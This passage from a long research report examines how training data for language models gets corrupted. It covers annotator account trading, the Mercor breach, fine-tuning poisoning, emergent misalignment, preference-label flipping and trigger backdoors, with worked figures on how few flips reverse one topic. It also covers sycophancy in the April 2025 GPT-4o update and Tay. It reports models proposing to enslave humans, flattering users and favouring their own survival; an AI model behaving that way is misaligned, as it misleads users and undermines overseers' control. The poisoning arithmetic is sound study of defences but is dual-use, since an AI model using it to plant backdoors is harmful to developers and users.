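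Annotators outside Scale AI also use chatbots. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They recorded keystrokes to see who had pasted text, and trained a classifier to recognise machine-written summaries. They estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model. The sample was only a few dozen people, but in a larger study the same group estimated that about 30 per cent of workers used one when given no instructions about chatbots. Asking workers not to use chatbots and making it harder to do so, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half.

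These workers did a tedious task for low pay, so the rate for well-paid specialists may be lower. But chatbots have improved a lot since 2023, and an expert paid by the hour could now get an acceptable legal memo from one in a minute.

A laboratory pays experts for knowledge that its models lack. If an expert submits a chatbot's answer, even a correct one, the laboratory may be paying for something its models could already produce. Suppliers also commonly check work by giving the same task to several people and comparing the results, which works only if people make mistakes independently. If three annotators rely on the same chatbot and it is wrong, their answers will match and the comparison will miss the error.

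### Accounts for sale

Even a supplier that checks degrees may not know who is doing the work. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade accounts on annotation platforms, especially Outlier, which Scale AI owns. The trade exists because Outlier pays according to the contributor's country, so someone in Nairobi can earn far more through a Spanish account than a Kenyan one.

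One reporter posed as a Spanish resident called Bartolome. A man with a Kenyan number asked for his address and phone number and began opening an Outlier account in his name. The man used a residential proxy, which routes traffic through an ordinary home connection in Spain and is harder to spot than a VPN. The reporter stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification. The man said he obtained ten such accounts a day.

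In another test, the reporters advertised for people to work on an existing account in return for 40 per cent of its earnings. Six people from Kenya replied. One said that the owner of a Canadian account was already giving him half.

Some of these claims deserve little trust. When Bartolome tried to buy a ready account for $70, the seller demanded another $30 for software, then another $50, and never handed anything over. The reporters didn't obtain a working account, so the investigation shows that many accounts are offered for sale but not how many traded accounts produce training data. Outlier also catches some of the traders, one of whom complained that the company had blocked 40 of his accounts. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts. It did not say whether it could be certain that the person who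 passes verification also does the work.

Someone who rents an account may still do good work. The man with the Canadian account said that poor work gets accounts suspended, so he has a good reason to do it well, and he may know more chemistry than the account's owner. But someone who wanted to plant bad data could also rent an account and, unlike a hacker, would be paid for every example.

### The Mercor breach

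In March 2026 hackers broke into Mercor through LiteLLM, free software that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), give their account in *Security Townhall Updates*.

The attack began with Trivy, a program that scans software for security holes. LiteLLM's automated build system ran Trivy without specifying a version, and it kept LiteLLM's publishing credentials where Trivy could read them. The attackers used a compromised version of Trivy to steal those credentials. On 24 March they published two versions of LiteLLM that contained malware. PyPI, the public repository for Python software, quarantined both after about 40 minutes.

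The malware reached Mercor in that time. It searched each computer for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to its experts, says that an intruder had access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data from them.

What the intruder took is partly a matter of claims. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, said it had about four terabytes and offered the data at auction. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), court filings and the hackers' own claims list:

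- 939 gigabytes of source code
- a user database of 211 gigabytes
- about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents

The laboratories worried most about their instructions for selecting and labelling data, which would reveal to a competitor what they are trying to teach their models. The Next Web, citing Wired, reports that the breach may have exposed these instructions. In *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Nolan (2026) writes that reports of leaked customer data sets were unconfirmed.

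When its investigation ended in June, Mercor (2026) announced that only a "very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had lost sensitive information. A lawsuit alleges that more than 40,000 people were affected. Both can be true, since 40,000 is less than 1 per cent of five million. Mercor also said that the effect on customers' information was very limited because many customers have the experts work on platforms of their own.

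Meta paused its work with Mercor, a spokesperson confirmed in a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. Meta later ended the relationship, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. This is hard to reconcile with Mercor's statement in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026).

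Former contractors also sued. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports at least seven class actions, which object to how the company monitored its contractors, among other things. The leaked material included screenshots of contractors' computers. Screen monitoring is one of the few ways to tell whether an expert is writing an answer or pasting it from a chatbot, so a supplier that stops monitoring screens to protect its workers' privacy will know less about where its data comes from.

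None of these sources shows that anyone tampered with training data at Mercor. The LiteLLM package that news reports call "poisoned" stole passwords, and no model was trained on it. Mercor's announcement and letter describe theft but don't mention whether the investigators looked for altered files. An intruder with six days and a collection of access keys might have been able to change something, but everything known about the hackers suggests they wanted money. Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October 2026, and Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that they soon tested stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use.

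Scale AI left a clearer opportunity for tampering that required no hacking. The company managed projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open, and some of the files were editable, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Business Insider, which found the files, reviewed 85 documents that included training data and instructions for annotators. There is no report that anyone tampered with them, but a saboteur could have done more harm by editing the instructions than by editing the data. If someone had changed a line to tell annotators that a good answer never recommends seeing a doctor, hundreds of honest people would have produced bad data that passed review.

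### Who would want to spoil it?

Hovde argues that the strategic value of expert data makes its suppliers a national security concern. Suppliers work so closely with AI labs that they learn which model abilities the labs want to improve. A foreign competitor that invested in an American supplier could obtain both the data and that knowledge. If American labs depended on a supplier that a competitor controlled, the competitor could withhold data or, in the worst case, poison it. Hovde recommends that the US government review foreign investment in these companies more strictly.

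Hovde's argument about theft is convincing, and the Mercor breach six months later supports it. The argument about poisoning is weaker, because Hovde cites no case of it and the data's value is a poor reason to expect one. A rival that steals the data, or a gang that hopes to auction it, wants it intact.

A competitor might still copy the data and then damage the original, and benefit from both. But if the customer's model got noticeably worse, the customer would look for the cause, and the supplier would lose a contract that may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Hovde accepts that foreign suppliers are safe to deal with as long as they value their reputation more than a government's favour. A hostile supplier could also stop selling the most useful data, which would be easier and legal.

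The most plausible poisoner is a government that wants a backdoor. Fewer than 100 examples were enough to create one in the fine-tuning experiments described in the previous section. A backdoor leaves the rest of the model's work intact, so the supplier could keep earning money and trust. The government would target models meant for a ministry, a power company or an army, so Hovde is right to advise watching suppliers to critical infrastructure and national security most closely.

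Workers with a grievance might also corrupt data. Landymore notes that many of Scale AI's workers have accused it of wage theft. Workers have access to the data and some idea of what reviewers overlook. An extortionist might not need to alter anything. After a breach like Mercor's, a gang could claim to have changed a few hundred examples and demand money to identify them. Without a clean copy, the victim would struggle to disprove the claim. Both scenarios are guesses. The people known to have put bad data into a supplier's system are the spammers, who only wanted to be paid.

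Customers seem to have forgiven Mercor quickly. In November 2026, less than eight months after the breach, investors valued the company at $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier (CNA, *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round*, 2026). If a supplier can lose that much data and still double in value, the market may not strongly reward careful data handling.

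### Why a few thousand examples matter

Fine-tuning can work with very little data. When OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, it hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts in the first stage of fine-tuning. In *LIMA*, Chunting Zhou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases.

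Fine-tuning needs so few examples because the model already has most of the knowledge from pretraining. The model can already write like a doctor, a swindler or a teenager, and fine-tuning teaches it which one to write like. Each example also makes up a far larger share of the fine-tuning data than a web page does of the pretraining data. Developers may also check this data less strictly than they filter web data, because they paid for it and trust it.

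*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, gives striking evidence that a small set of faulty data can change a model's behaviour well beyond the subject of that data. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model open questions on subjects other than programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave answers they called misaligned about 20 per cent of the time, including proposals to enslave humans and dangerous advice to a user who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was 6 per cent.

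A model fine-tuned on secure code behaved normally, and so did one fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it for a security class. Insecure code alone therefore doesn't explain the result. The model seems to be affected by what the examples imply about the assistant writing the code. An assistant that secretly gives people dangerous code is malicious, and a model can fit such examples by becoming more malicious in general, which may be easier than learning to be malicious only when writing code.

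The number of different examples mattered too. Models trained on only 500 of them, repeated to keep the amount of training the same, were much less misaligned than models trained on all 6,000. The team could also make the misalignment appear only when a trigger was present.

Wrong advice is closer than insecure code to what a careless supplier might deliver. Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested its effects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated sets of 6,000 incorrect answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set. The model became broadly misaligned in every case. Subtly wrong answers, which a reviewer is more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

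The team then mixed correct and incorrect answers to find out how much bad data it takes. Depending on the field, misalignment appeared when somewhere between 25 and 75 per cent of the answers were wrong. At the lower end, that is:

25% × 6,000 = 1,500 wrong answers

A backdoor needs less than a tenth as many. As with web text, this is probably because clean examples counteract general faults but not a hidden response to a trigger.

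Spammers could therefore cause broad misalignment by corrupting a large share of a data set. But they won't plant a backdoor by chance, because they don't coordinate.

A large laboratory is fairly well protected against broad misalignment from a bad supplier. If one supplier provides a tenth of the fine-tuning data and a third of its work is wrong, about 3 per cent of all the fine-tuning data is bad, far below the lowest threshold in OpenAI's experiment. The damage is also easy to undo. OpenAI's team used about 120 good examples to restore a model that they had made misaligned with insecure code. They also found a warning sign. An internal pattern of activity that they associate with villainous characters could strengthen when only 5 per cent of the data was wrong, before the model gave any misaligned answers.

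Lower shares of bad data can still make a model worse at its intended task. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Jian Ouyang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of right and wrong answers in coding, finance, health and law. When 10 to 25 per cent of the answers were wrong, the model performed much worse in the field it was trained on, although its general behaviour deteriorated less. A project like Bulba Experts could plausibly reach that share of bad data in a single subject.

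Smaller companies have less protection from bad data. Foody describes a growing business in which companies train open models for their own purposes with data from Mercor. If one supplier provides all the fine-tuning data, no other data dilutes its mistakes, and the company is much closer to the conditions of Betley's experiment than a large laboratory is. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open models on bad medical advice, reckless financial tips and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. They got misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and saw the effect even in a model with half a billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone.

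## Models trained on human preferences: experiments with altered rankings

Corruption is harder to recognise in people's rankings than in the answers experts write to show a model what to say, because a ranking records only which of two answers someone preferred. A reviewer can catch a false medical claim by reading it, but a swapped preference label looks like an honest difference of taste.

The suppliers described in the previous section employ many of the people who do this ranking. Researchers mostly use public collections of rankings instead, especially HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers that Anthropic published in 2022.

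### From rankings to scores

A reward model turns these choices into numbers. The standard method is the Bradley-Terry rule, which two statisticians proposed in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a score, and that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent.

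The reward model is usually a language model that the developer has altered to output one number instead of text. Training adjusts it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under the rule. If a share p of people prefer A, the gap that fits best is

score gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

The developer then trains the language model on these scores. If training reaches its theoretical optimum, the model's odds of giving A rather than B are its original odds multiplied by e^(score gap / β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model.

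Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced in 2023, uses the same relation in reverse. Since the score gap determines how far the odds should move, the change in the odds can replace the score gap. DPO puts that change into the Bradley-Terry rule and adjusts the language model directly until it fits the recorded choices. The developer doesn't have to train a reward model or have the language model write new answers during training, so DPO is simpler and takes less computation.

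### Ten thousand flips or three hundred

Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons between a safe and an unsafe answer, and people prefer the safe one in 90 per cent of them. The score gap is then ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20.

Careless annotators then flip 10 per cent of the labels at random. The safe answer now wins 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of the comparisons, and the gap in scores shrinks to 1.52. The safe answer still scores higher, and will as long as fewer than half of all labels are flipped at random.

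An attacker might instead choose one topic, such as mixing household chemicals, that accounts for 500 of the comparisons. If the attacker flips 300 of these without looking at the labels, the safe answer wins in 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42 per cent of the 500. The gap on that topic is then −0.32, which means the unsafe answer scores higher.

The table's last column shows what a model would do if it started out equally likely to give either answer and was then trained to the optimum with β = 0.1, a common setting.

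| Labels | Comparisons won by the safe answer | Score gap | Safe answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 2.20 | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 random flips (10%) | 82% | 1.52 | Over 99.9% |
| 300 flips on one topic (0.3%) | 42% on that topic | −0.32 | 4% on that topic |

Training exaggerates small differences in score, so which answer scores higher matters far more than the size of the gap. The concentration of bad labels also matters more than the overall share of labels that are corrupted. In a model's training data, 300 errors concentrated on one topic reverse its behaviour on that topic, while 10,000 scattered errors have almost no effect. An attacker who reads the labels and flips only those that favour the safe answer needs to flip just 201.

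No annotator in a large pool is likely to see 300 of the 500 comparisons on one topic, but a chemist could if a supplier sends all its chemistry questions to a few chemists.

The calculation assumes the reward model learns the topic separately. A real reward model applies what it learns about one topic to others, so unaltered comparisons about other dangerous mixtures would partly counteract the flipped ones. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how much concentrating the flips matters in practice, using about 102,000 comparisons from two publicly available safety datasets.

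They first trained a reward model on clean labels, then analysed it with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into features that people can interpret. They found 32 features related to safety, including one that responds to harmful or discriminatory content, and used them to pick out the comparisons from which the model learned most about safety. They then flipped the labels on some of these comparisons and trained new reward models. The scores below are the percentages of test pairs in which a model with 1 billion parameters scored the better answer higher.

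| Labels flipped | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 0.5%, chosen for safety | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| 5%, chosen for safety | 71.8 | 91.3 |
| 5%, at random | 92.8 | 84.1 |

About 510 chosen flips clearly damaged the safety score, while 5,100 random ones did it no damage. A model with 3 billion parameters gave similar results. A developer who checked only the chat score would have noticed the random errors and missed the attack.

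Even so, the reward model with 510 flips still preferred the safe answer in most cases. Shi and colleagues also didn't use the damaged reward models to train a chatbot. An attacker would need time to analyse the data and access to it, which is easy to get if the collection is public. Developers can use the same tool to clean their data. Removing the 4 per cent of comparisons that contributed least to safety raised the smaller model's safety score to 94.2.

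### The first attacks

In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr carried out one of the first thorough tests, on Llama 2 models with up to 13 billion parameters. They added a trigger word to some prompts in the HH-RLHF preference dataset and swapped the labels for those prompts, so that the harmful answer was ranked higher. With 0.5 per cent of the data poisoned, the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers to triggered prompts fell from 75 to 44 per cent. They had to poison about 5 per cent to make the finished chatbot give harmful answers when the trigger was present.

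In RankPoison, also from 2023, a malicious annotator flips labels so that longer answers rank higher. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025), the model wrote noticeably longer answers, and in one version did so only when the prompt began with a trigger word. Best-of-Venom, a 2024 study by Tim Baumgärtner and colleagues, added new comparisons instead of flipping existing ones. Additions equal to 1 to 5 per cent of the original data were enough to make a model mention a chosen company or person in a favourable or hostile tone.

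In 2024, Pankayaraj Pathmanathan and colleagues reported that poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data used for DPO could make a model give harmful answers, compared with at least 4 per cent for methods that use a reward model. Tests of 21 models with the benchmark PoisonBench, from the same year, showed that larger models were not reliably more resistant. According to Abbas and colleagues, the tests also showed that models often responded to variations of the trigger that had never appeared in the poisoned data.

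These attackers all need access to the preference data. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) describes an attack through the training software instead. Many developers use free tools for preference training, and the most popular, TRL, had more than 8 million downloads by early 2025. A tampered version could use a hidden classifier to find comparisons on the attacker's topic and flip them just before training. The developer's own copy of the data would stay unchanged, so checking it against a published hash would not reveal the attack. The LiteLLM attack shows that criminals can get malicious code into such tools, at least for a short time.

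Entezami and Naseh tested the idea with 6,192 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a quarter of which involved hate speech. They flipped between a quarter and all of the hate-speech comparisons, or 6 to 25 per cent of the full set. They trained reward models on the altered data and used them to train versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, with up to 762 million parameters. The language models' answers got worse even when only 6 per cent of the comparisons were flipped.

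The evidence that this attack works is weak. The team judged the answers with their clean reward model, which picked the better answer only about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The damage also didn't follow a consistent pattern across model sizes. Still, the experiment identifies a method of attack that checks on annotators can't prevent.

### Why a reward model can take more poison

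DPO trains the language model directly on comparisons. A poisoned comparison contains the full text of a harmful answer, and training makes that text more probable.

With a reward model, the same comparison only changes how answers are scored. The reward model can reward a harmful answer only if the language model writes one during training, in response to a prompt with the trigger. A language model already fine-tuned to be harmless rarely does so, and the penalty for drifting makes it even less likely. Rando and Tramèr's results fit this explanation, because corrupting their reward model took a tenth as many altered comparisons as corrupting the chatbot.

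However, the gap between 0.5 and 4 per cent probably overstates the difference. Pathmanathan's team reached the lower figure by poisoning the most influential comparisons, and an experiment by Shi and colleagues shows how much that helps against a reward model too.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) explain in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* why a single flipped label can influence DPO so much. ("Offline" means the developer collects all the comparisons before training.) Suppose the model already ranks the better answer higher with 90 per cent probability. An honest comparison that agrees pulls the model with a strength of only 0.1, because there is little left to correct. If someone flips the label, the same comparison pulls in the opposite direction with a strength of 0.9, so it cancels nine honest ones.

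These two strengths add up to 1, whatever the model has learned so far. Yang and colleagues prove this for log-linear models, a simplified class in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. An attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every possible flip before training begins. Finding the smallest set of flips that produces a particular model is a hard combinatorial problem, so the team developed two approximate methods and tested them on synthetic data and a public collection of Reddit preferences. The faster method picks one flip at a time and worked much better when different comparisons pushed the model in clearly different directions.

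### How many are needed to change everything

Several of these attacks need only a small share of the data. A theoretical paper seems to point the other way. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, ask how many comparisons an attacker must add to make a model behave in almost exactly the way the attacker wants. In the simplest setting with a reward model, where each conversation is a single question and answer, they prove that the smallest number needed is at most about

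(λs² + 2ns) / 0.28

where n is the number of clean comparisons, s measures the size of the score differences the attacker wants, and λ is a setting that keeps scores small. With n = 100,000, s = 1 and a small λ, this is roughly 720,000, or seven times the original data.

The formula gives only an upper bound: 720,000 poisoned comparisons are enough, but 700 might also be enough. Yang and colleagues cite this work as showing that an attacker "needs to append numerous poisoned preference pairs", in numbers that grow with the original data set, but an upper bound can't show that. Nika and colleagues prove a minimum only for DPO. That minimum subtracts the number of clean comparisons, so for a large data set it can fall below zero, in which case it doesn't exclude an attack of any size.

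Better evidence comes from Yang and colleagues' own paper, which proves a real minimum for flips against DPO:

number of flips ≥ G / 2β

G is the combined pull of all the clean comparisons on a model that already behaves as the attacker wants. If a developer collects twice as many comparisons of the same kind, G doubles, and so does the minimum number of flips. The number of flips needed to reverse a preference that most of the data supports should therefore grow in proportion to the size of the data set.

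This doesn't conflict with the experiments, because the attackers want different things. Nika's attacker must control the model's behaviour in every situation and overcome all the clean data. An attacker who wants to change one behaviour has to overcome only the comparisons relevant to it. In the household chemicals example, an attacker who adds comparisons needs 401 to overturn the 450 to 50 majority for the safe answer. That number stays the same even if the developer adds a million comparisons about poetry. With a rare trigger, there may be no clean comparisons to overcome.

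The theory also assumes that models are log-linear or have linear scores, and that the attacker knows everything about the training and can write a pair of answers that differ in any way required. No real attack meets these assumptions. Nika and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to other models.

They also conclude that DPO resists attack better than RLHF with a reward model when the attacker's target is far from the model's starting point, which seems to contradict Pathmanathan's team. The proof compares a lower bound for DPO with an upper bound for RLHF, so it is informative only when the lower bound is above zero. That requires a small data set or a very distant target. A backdoor leaves most of the model's behaviour unchanged, so its target may be close to the starting point. DPO could well make it harder than RLHF does to change the model's behaviour completely, but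 easier to corrupt a single behaviour.

The same three researchers propose a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026). The developer guesses the largest number of labels an attacker could have flipped, say 300, and removes the 300 comparisons whose flips would have the most effect. The size of that effect depends on how different the two answers are, not on which one won, so the method works without knowing which labels are false. A gentler version gives these comparisons less weight instead of removing them.

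The defence removes some good data, and its guarantee is weakest where a targeted attack would do the most harm. The guarantee limits the average effect of the remaining flips across the whole data set. With 300 flips in 100,000 comparisons, that average is tiny, but the calculation above shows that it can still include a complete reversal on one topic. The proof also limits the change in the model, but that limit is looser where there are few comparisons to constrain the model. Simple trimming helps most when the attacker has flipped the most influential comparisons, and an attacker who knows about the defence can flip others instead.

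### Honest labels, bad result

In all of these attacks, somebody changes labels or adds comparisons. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that preference training can also go wrong when every labeler answers honestly. Labelers often compare answers generated by the model being trained, and their labels record which answer is better but not why. If the better answers tend to share a flaw, training rewards the flaw too.

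In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, to respond in two ways to prompts containing the phrase "can you". About half the time it gave a good answer that mentioned AI, even where AI was irrelevant, and the rest of the time it gave a poor answer that didn't mention AI. The researchers generated four answers to each of 5,120 prompts from the HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers kept the best and worst as a pair.

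In 41 per cent of the pairs, only the winning answer mentioned AI, and in 0.12 per cent only the losing answer did. People who ranked the answers in a survey showed much the same pattern. But when two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79 per cent of the time. The reward model trained on its rankings still chose the one with "AI" in 77 per cent of cases.

Before preference training, the prepared model mentioned AI in 19 per cent of its answers. The rate was 42 per cent for prompts with the trigger phrase and 12 per cent for prompts without it, so the behaviour had already spread beyond its trigger. These figures imply that only about a quarter of the test prompts contained the phrase. After preference training, practically all of the model's answers mentioned AI, both with the reward model and with DPO.

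The team found the same kind of increase for nine other worrying habits, including sexist claims, promotion of Tesla or Coca-Cola, and statements in favour of the model's own survival. These tests used a simpler method, in which the model writes up to 16 answers and the reward model picks one. Replacing the reward model with one from elsewhere didn't solve the problem. Four independent reward models that slightly penalised the word "AI" still picked more answers containing it, because those answers were better. The increase stopped only when the team removed the difference in quality.

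The largest effects came from a model that the researchers had prepared. When they used the skewed comparisons to train two ordinary models, mentions of AI rose from 10 to 21 per cent in one and from 11 to 15 per cent in the other. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether a strong link between a flaw and quality would arise without such preparation. Weaker links do exist; for example, good answers are often longer than bad ones, and reward models are known to favour length.

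An attacker could also create this link deliberately. Someone who supplies fine-tuning data could write excellent answers that all favour one brand and mix them with mediocre ones that don't. Honest annotators, preferring the better answers, would then strengthen the bias at the next stage, whereas in the web-text experiments later training often weakened the effects of poisoning. When the team mixed skewed comparisons into ordinary HH-RLHF data, 5 per cent was enough to produce an increase comparable to the original one.

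None of the remedies worked well. Reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features slowed the spread of the word but also held back much of the improvement in the answers. Collecting new preferences from the improved model and starting again suppressed the effect by the fifth round, but held back the improvement to a similar degree. By then nearly all the new answers mentioned AI, so the word no longer distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones. The team's detector looks for prompts whose answers fall into two separate groups with different scores, but it had a false positive rate of 56 per cent.

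### Small open models and frontier practice

The models described here had between 117 million and 13 billion parameters, and most learned from one fixed public collection of comparisons. Leading laboratories train much larger models and repeatedly collect new comparisons. They may also combine human rankings with AI judges, rubrics and checkable rewards, which reduces the influence of a flipped human label. Laboratories don't publish enough about their preference data for anyone to work out how many flips would matter. The poison rates of 0.5 and 5 per cent in these studies are therefore poor estimates of the rate that would matter for a frontier model.

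The effect of concentrating wrong labels on one topic is more likely to carry over to other systems. Any system that fits scores to comparisons will learn the wrong preference on a topic if most of the labels on that topic are wrong and nothing else corrects them. Using a larger reward model doesn't obviously help, since it may be better at learning an exception for a single topic. An AI judge can correct the human labels only if it doesn't make the same mistake. Collecting labels repeatedly also replaces old ones, but a corrupt annotator who keeps the job can flip the new ones.

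To test whether large preference sets protect against a narrow attack, a laboratory could keep the number of flipped rankings on one topic fixed while increasing the rest of the data, as Souly and colleagues did with web text. If the attack needed about the same number of flips at every size, large sets would offer little protection.

The experiments are a much better guide to what happens outside the largest laboratories than inside them. A university, start-up or government agency that adapts an open model may well download a public preference set, run DPO once with free software, and check the result with a standard benchmark, which is almost exactly the process the researchers attacked.

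## Systems that learn from their users: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers pay most of the people who write and rank answers for them, and can choose whom to hire. Many products also collect judgements from their own users, who click thumbs up or down under a chatbot's answer, mark an email as spam or give a film four stars. This data costs the company almost nothing, but anyone with an account can add to it, and it can change what the product does within weeks or even hours.

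The most instructive failure of this kind had no attacker.

### Five days in April

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback.

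OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and adjustments to memory, which lets ChatGPT use what a person told it earlier. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

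OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but an example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant.

| Answer | Main signal | Users' ratings | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest warning | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering encouragement | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

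The flattering answer scores higher once the ratings count for more than a third of the score, even if both answers and everyone's opinion of them stay the same. Training exaggerates small differences in score, as the arithmetic on flipped rankings showed, so even a slightly higher score can change the model's behaviour a great deal.

OpenAI thinks the ratings "likely" amplified the shift, and that each of the other changes may have contributed. Neither account describes retraining the model without the ratings, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the shift they caused.

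Neither account mentions fake votes or any other manipulation. As far as anyone knows, the ratings were sincere, and in that sense the data had integrity. OpenAI's mistake was to treat how much users liked the answers as a measure of how good the answers were. Collecting more ratings wouldn't have helped. Careless clicks tend to cancel out in a large sample, but a preference that most users share, such as wanting to hear that their plan is brilliant, does not.

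The checks before release had much the same weakness. Results from OpenAI's offline tests, which cover personality as well as skills such as mathematics and coding, generally looked good. The company then gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared the results with those for the old model. That comparison relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it partly repeated the measurement that had skewed the training.

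Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but did not require new models to pass a test for flattery. It released the update on the strength of favourable numbers, despite the testers' unease. OpenAI has since called this the wrong decision and promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release.

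The update reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation. This quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so many people could have received bad advice, but OpenAI gives no estimate of the harm.

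### Tay

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it about 16 hours later, after users had got it to praise Hitler and insult feminists. CNNMoney (2016) reported that Microsoft called this a "coordinated attack".

In BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, Alex Kantrowitz writes that Tay absorbed hate speech as part of its learning process, but that many of the most glaring examples came from users who told it to "repeat after me". Those replies don't necessarily show that Tay had learned anything from its users.

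Repetition doesn't explain all of Tay's hateful replies. When asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up, and CNNMoney notes that some users tricked the bot into agreeing with hateful statements. Nextgov's *Microsoft's Chatbot Became a Racist Jerk After Less Than a Day* (2016) concludes that it is unclear how much Tay "learned", which still seems right.

In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, objects to the word "learning" for what Microsoft's chatbot Tay did. He describes Tay as a program that recorded users' words, cut them up and reassembled them. The distinction hardly matters for the integrity of the data, because a user has still corrupted the program if it stores their insult and later posts part of it to someone else.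 Hammond lists some obvious remedies, such as preventing the bot from learning from a single user or from repeating newly learned material in public.

### Spam reported as safe

Spammers have a stronger motive than the people who attacked Tay, because every message that gets past a filter may earn them money. Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that advanced spammer groups regularly tried to skew Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

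The purpose is to move the filter's learned boundary between good and bad mail. If enough accounts vouch for messages advertising fake pills, the next version of the filter may let similar messages through. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of the four attempts worked, and he has good reason to be discreet in public about his employer's defences. His account does show that criminals try to poison training data, which no one has shown for the expert data in earlier sections.

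He recommends three defences. The first is to limit how much any user or internet address can contribute to the training data. Suppose a spammer has 1,000 accounts and each reports 1,000 messages:

1,000 accounts × 1,000 reports = 1,000,000 false reports

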